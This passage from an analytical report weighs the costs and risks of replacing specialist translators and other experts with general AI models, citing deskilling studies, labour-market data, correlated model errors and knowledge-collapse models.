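A patient whose sheet is late goes home with the English one. For Spanish speakers who rely on translators, that gives 3,760 × 1% + 940 × 10%, or about 132 patients at risk. A translator costs $60 a sheet, a reviewer $25 and the model $1. The totals for the year are:

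| | Spanish speakers at risk | Haitian Creole speakers at risk | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 132 | 18 | 150 | $235,000 |
| Model alone | 47 | 36 | 83 | $5,000 |
| Model with reviewer | 37 | 15 | 52 | $122,000 |

The model alone would almost halve the total risk for about a fiftieth of the cost. But a hospital that looked only at the total would miss that the number of Haitian Creole speakers at risk would double, from 18 to 36. Giving all 300 Haitian Creole speakers the English sheet would put fewer of them at risk, 30.

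The model with a reviewer is the safest choice in both languages and costs about half as much as translators. It is also the only model option the federal rule allows, because discharge instructions are technical and their accuracy is essential. Review is much better value in Haitian Creole, where it costs about $250 for each patient kept out of danger, than in Spanish, where it costs about $11,000. If HHS relaxed the rule and the hospital had to save money, the hospital should cut the Spanish reviews first.

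Late sheets still affect 90 Haitian Creole speakers a year, including nine of the 15 who remain at risk. Sending these patients home with an unreviewed translation would be no improvement if the model's error rate is 12%, and the exception for emergencies probably doesn't cover an ordinary Friday evening. The hospital could have a telephone interpreter explain the English sheet instead. If that reduced the share of these patients at risk from 10% to 2%, about 8 of the 300 Haitian Creole speakers would be at risk, or 2.7%. The hospital would then meet a minimum standard of 3% in both languages.

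The least certain number is the model's 12% error rate in Haitian Creole. Suppose it comes from a test in which 12 of 100 sheets contained a dangerous error. The true rate could then be between about 7% and 20%. Review is safer than the model alone whenever the rate is above 5.1%, so the test is large enough to justify keeping the reviewer, provided the other estimates are roughly right. The test is too small to show whether an unreviewed translation is safer than the English sheet, because the English sheet's 10% risk falls within that range.

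The hospital should repeat the test when the vendor changes the model, and compare several models in Haitian Creole before signing a contract. It should also check how its records list patients' languages. If a clerk has entered a Haitian patient as a French speaker, the model may produce an excellent French translation, and a French reviewer will approve a sheet that the patient can't read.

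## What happens to expertise after the specialists are withdrawn

Under premise 4, the organisation withdraws the specialist and so loses both a comparison for the model's work and a fallback when the model fails. A hospital that still employs a translator can have a bad leaflet corrected the day someone notices it. Once the translator has gone, the error may go unnoticed, and even if someone notices it, the hospital may wait months for a person who can fix it. How much this matters depends on how fast expertise disappears and how long it takes to rebuild.

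### Losing the comparison

An organisation that sees only the general model's answers can't tell how much better a specialist's would have been. The 2026 translation competition already lacked this comparison for Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh.

Even a comparison with working specialists can mislead if AI has changed how they work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to point out possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Before the software arrived, doctors at these centres found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations without the software and 25.3% of those with it. Anyone who saw only the two later figures would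 probably credit the software with an improvement.

The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the software made care worse overall. But the software looked good partly because the doctors' unaided results had dropped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials of such software may have overstated its benefit for the same reason.

An LLM judge used in place of the missing specialist can misgrade answers because of its own mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong where its own were wrong, and it would do the same to a specialist.

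An organisation can still make some comparisons between models and specialists without keeping every specialist, by storing specialists' answers to past cases and testing each new model on them. The Polish decline was discovered only because the centres had records from before the software. Stored answers go out of date as laws and treatments change, though, and can't cover kinds of case that arise later. Losing the comparison with specialists matters most for credence goods such as translations and contracts, whose quality buyers often can't judge even after using them.

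### Whether skills fade

The Polish study followed 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres installed the software in late 2021, doctors used it on some dates and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations without AI from the three months before installation with 648 examinations without AI from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while doctors got used to the software. Detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have come to rely on the software and become less attentive without it.

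Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists and may have changed the mix of patients they saw. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates were partly due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, but there were too few for a reliable comparison.

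Later studies have not found a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. This table gives the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
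|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed from its first by more than chance could explain. The data don't rule out a drop of up to about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, but a lasting drop as large as Poland's is unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish drop may therefore reflect a habit of attention that wears off once doctors stop using the software.

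*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in detection without AI at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 4,712 patients over three years. Its result is harder to reconcile with the Polish study's because AI remained in use throughout. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which would have hidden some loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

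All of these doctors kept performing colonoscopies, and their software was a specialist tool. A translator who changes careers stops practising altogether, and these studies don't show how well that person would translate after five years away. The studies do suggest that premise 4 depends more on whether specialists stay in the profession than on how a few months of using AI affects a working specialist.

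### Fewer translators and fewer ways to become one

Translation offers the clearest labour-market evidence, because software was competing with translators long before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010. Greater use of the app was associated with lower employment of translators. An instrumental-variable analysis, which relies on variation in adoption that should affect translators' jobs only through use of the app, supported a causal link. Their VoxEU column, *Lost in translation* (2025), adds that better machine translation also reduced demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs, so fewer people may set out to become translators.

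More recent figures also show a decline. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times newsletter, reports that translators' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak and that their typical pay has fallen below the national average. These data cover only employees, but freelance work has fallen too, with the number of new translation projects on major online marketplaces dropping by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The decline has been uneven, at least at first. *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline*, in The Brussels Times, reports that just under a third of the 114 translators in a Belgian survey increased their turnover in 2024.

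The remaining work has also changed. Agencies increasingly pay translators to correct a machine's draft, and one subtitler told the Financial Times that an agency's rate had dropped from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. Many experienced translators said they refuse this work, and less skilled people are taking their place. These accounts come from interviews and don't show how common the problem is. But a hospital that relies on a human reviewer should check who now does the reviewing, because a less skilled person with the same job title may be a weaker safeguard.

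Junior hiring in law had not dropped by the class of 2024. The National Association for Law Placement reported that 93.4% of that year's American law graduates with known outcomes had found jobs within about ten months, its highest rate on record. Large firms recruit up to two years ahead, so many of those offers predate the current AI models. The worry for later years is that general models now do the research and first drafts from which junior lawyers learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a 2025 economic model by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level tasks can slow long-term growth, because novices no longer pick up unwritten skills by working with experts.

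Rare specialties may be at risk even where general models can't do the rare work, because the specialists may depend on routine work for most of their income. Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year, $54,000 from routine documents and $6,000 from asylum cases. If a general model takes over 80% of the routine work, the translator's income falls to $16,800. To restore it, the fees for asylum work would have to rise about eightfold. The translator may leave the profession instead, and the courts would lose an asylum translator. This is an inference from how such specialists earn their living, not a measured effect.

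The market could also adapt by concentrating the rare work among fewer specialists. If eight translators each had $6,000 of asylum work, one of them could take all of it and earn nearly the old income. Remote interpreting makes this easier, and the remaining translator might become better at asylum cases by doing more of them. But this works only if buyers know they need a specialist, and it leaves nobody to check that translator's work or take over when they retire.

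### Second opinions from similar models

An organisation without specialists might ask a second general model to check the first. This helps only when the two disagree, because if both make the same mistake, the check appears to confirm it. Kim and colleagues measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

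*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for 15 models in a tail domain. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, so following the majority was less accurate than using that model alone.

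The invented office can illustrate the cost. Its general model gets 120 of 300 rare cases wrong. Suppose each case has three possible wrong answers and the office investigates whenever a second opinion differs from the first:

| Second opinion | Also wrong in | Same wrong answer, so no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate model with unrelated errors | 48 cases | 16 cases |
| Similar model, wrong in 80% of the same cases | 96 cases | 84 cases |
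| Specialist with unrelated errors | 14 cases | 5 cases |

The middle row uses the 87% agreement rate from the Colombian study, but the 80% overlap is invented. In that row, checking with the second model alerts the office to fewer than a third of the errors. Checking with the specialist alerts it to almost all of them, and the specialist is also much more likely to give the right answer.

Shared errors also affect the same people at different organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of this difference is probably due to applicants who were unsuitable for the job, not to error. But someone wrongly rejected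 by one firm's model has less chance of a fresh judgement from the next.

Some of the measured agreement between models comes from flawed tests, as *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found when it examined questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. People also choose the same tempting wrong answers, especially if they learned from the same textbook. It would therefore be fairer to compare the models' agreement with how often two specialists make the same mistake than with the rate expected from random guessing.

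Errors can also become rarer as they become more correlated. A strong model may fail only on the hardest questions, where other strong models fail too, and still serve every client better than a weak model with unusual mistakes. Once somebody finds a shared fault, the developer can correct it for everyone, whereas someone has to correct ten lawyers with different misconceptions one by one. But a second general model is unlikely to help find the shared fault.

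### Models of knowledge collapse

If many organisations withdraw specialists at once, the damage might spread to the knowledge everyone relies on. Andrew Peterson calls this knowledge collapse, which *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. In Peterson's model, people choose between traditional learning and a cheaper AI that leaves out rare material. When AI made learning 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as without the discount.

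The result assumes that AI leaves out rare material. That assumption now looks too strong for well-documented facts, because leading models have stored most of them. But the models often fail to recall these facts, and a person who has never heard of a fact won't know to press for it.

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, AI can reduce how much people add to shared knowledge even when its advice is good. A good decision needs both shared knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who study a case for themselves also learn a little that is useful to others. AI advice about the case gives them less reason to study it, so they add less to shared knowledge. Each person ignores this loss because almost all of it falls on others.

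The shared stock changes from one period to the next as follows:

next V = 1 / (1/V + λ·I·e) + Σ²

V is the uncertainty that remains in shared knowledge, so a lower V means that people know more. I is the number of people who pool what they learn, e is the effort each makes, and λ is how much that effort reveals. Σ² is the uncertainty that a changing world adds each period. Suppose V is 0.25, people's combined effort λ·I·e is 2 and Σ² is 1/12. Learning lowers V to 1/(1/0.25 + 2) = 1/6, and changes in the world raise it back to 1/6 + 1/12 = 0.25, so new learning exactly replaces what goes out of date. If AI advice halves people's effort, V rises to 1/5 + 1/12, or about 0.28. With less shared knowledge, studying a case is less rewarding, so effort falls again.

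Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. A society with little shared knowledge loses the rest only if a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by more than about 4%. If people respond less than that, shared knowledge settles at a lower level. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this response. The model's prediction of total collapse therefore depends on an untested and rather extreme assumption, but it predicts some loss even if people respond less strongly.

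Another key assumption is that AI adds nothing to shared knowledge. This is clearly wrong in some fields, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension where AI generates some knowledge without human effort, collapse leaves some knowledge instead of none. The assumption is more plausible for the customs of a county court, which somebody has to observe and write down. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical, separate generations. Real professions have older members who can pass on what they know, as long as younger ones still join.

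There is some evidence of the first step. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A count of posts can't show how many of the missing posts would have taught anyone something new. The critique also considers the proposed remedy politically unworkable. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, governments would temporarily ban AI agents that give such advice and then permanently cap their accuracy. Both sides agree that pooling human knowledge better would help. In the model, a larger pool makes collapse less likely, which suggests that rare specialties are more at risk because they have few members to contribute.

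*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, compares systems that gather knowledge on one topic or from one community with a single system that gathers everything. According to its theorem, replacing the specialised systems with the single one worsens learning in at least one dimension. This gives a reason to expect a loss somewhere, but that loss could be small or in a subject where errors do little harm.

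People can also protect themselves by checking what they copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulations of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off on average because too few people learn anything new. The paradox disappears when people whose copied answer fails then learn for themselves. This protects people less with credence goods, because they may never learn that the copied answer failed.

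### Experts freed for harder cases

General models could also strengthen expertise by taking over routine work. The Financial Times newsletter reports that experienced software developers now spend less time writing code and more on judgement and coordination. The specialist software in the Swedish mammography trial reduced radiologists' reading work and found more cancers. A hospital could use the freed hours for difficult scans or training.

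AI can help new specialists too. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while using it, and the Minnesota law students who had used AI to summarise legal materials did better on the next step, which they completed without it. A model can also preserve knowledge that few people could otherwise reach. If a retiring translator leaves behind annotated documents and a glossary, the model can retrieve them for every later user. Judgement that the translator never wrote down will be lost unless somebody works alongside them before they retire.

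Whether experts benefit depends partly on which tasks AI takes over. Developers gave up much of the typing and kept the design, while translators who correct machine drafts kept the checking but lost the part many of them enjoyed, working out how to convey the meaning. It also depends on what the employer does with the time saved. The hours saved on reading mammograms could mean more time for hard cases or fewer radiologists, and the trial can't show which a hospital will choose.

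### The value of keeping some specialists

When a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on the way, it can be worth giving something up to keep the choice open. Economists call this option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in 1974 about building on wild land, which is hard to restore. Dismissing a hospital's only Haitian Creole translator is easier to reverse, but finding or training another may take years.

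Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that its general model is much worse than its specialist in a tail domain. If so, the extra errors do $200,000 of harm a year. Keeping the specialist on a small contract for the first year costs $30,000, and rebuilding the expertise after dismissal takes three years. Assume that the hospital discovers any problem after one year either way:

- If it dismisses the specialist and the model is worse, it suffers one year of harm before the discovery and three more while it rebuilds, $800,000 in total. The expected loss is 30% of that, or $240,000.
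- If it keeps the specialist and the model is worse, it suffers only the first year of harm. The expected loss is 30% of $200,000, plus the $30,000 contract, or $90,000.

Keeping the specialist on a $30,000 contract saves the hospital $150,000 on average, even though there is a 70% chance that the hospital will never need the fallback. The contract is worth its price whenever the chance of a problem exceeds 5%. If the hospital could hire an equally good replacement overnight, the $30,000 would be wasted.

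The example probably understates the benefit, because a hospital without a specialist may take much longer to notice the problem. If noticing it took five years, the expected loss from dismissal would double to $480,000. The specialist should therefore spend the year handling real cases alongside the model, which keeps their skills in use and lets the hospital compare the two. If they do equally well on enough cases, the chance of a problem may fall below 5%, and the hospital can reasonably end the contract. It should reconsider if the vendor plans to replace the model or the hospital starts seeing a different kind of patient.

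Ten small hospitals could split the $30,000 and pay $3,000 each. The contract would then be worthwhile for a hospital that put the chance of a problem at just 0.5%. Each might be tempted to let the other nine pay, so a health ministry or professional body may have to organise it. The hospitals would also need a plan for expanding the service quickly, because if all ten use the same general model, they may discover the same weakness at around the same time, and one translator can't take over the work of ten hospitals.
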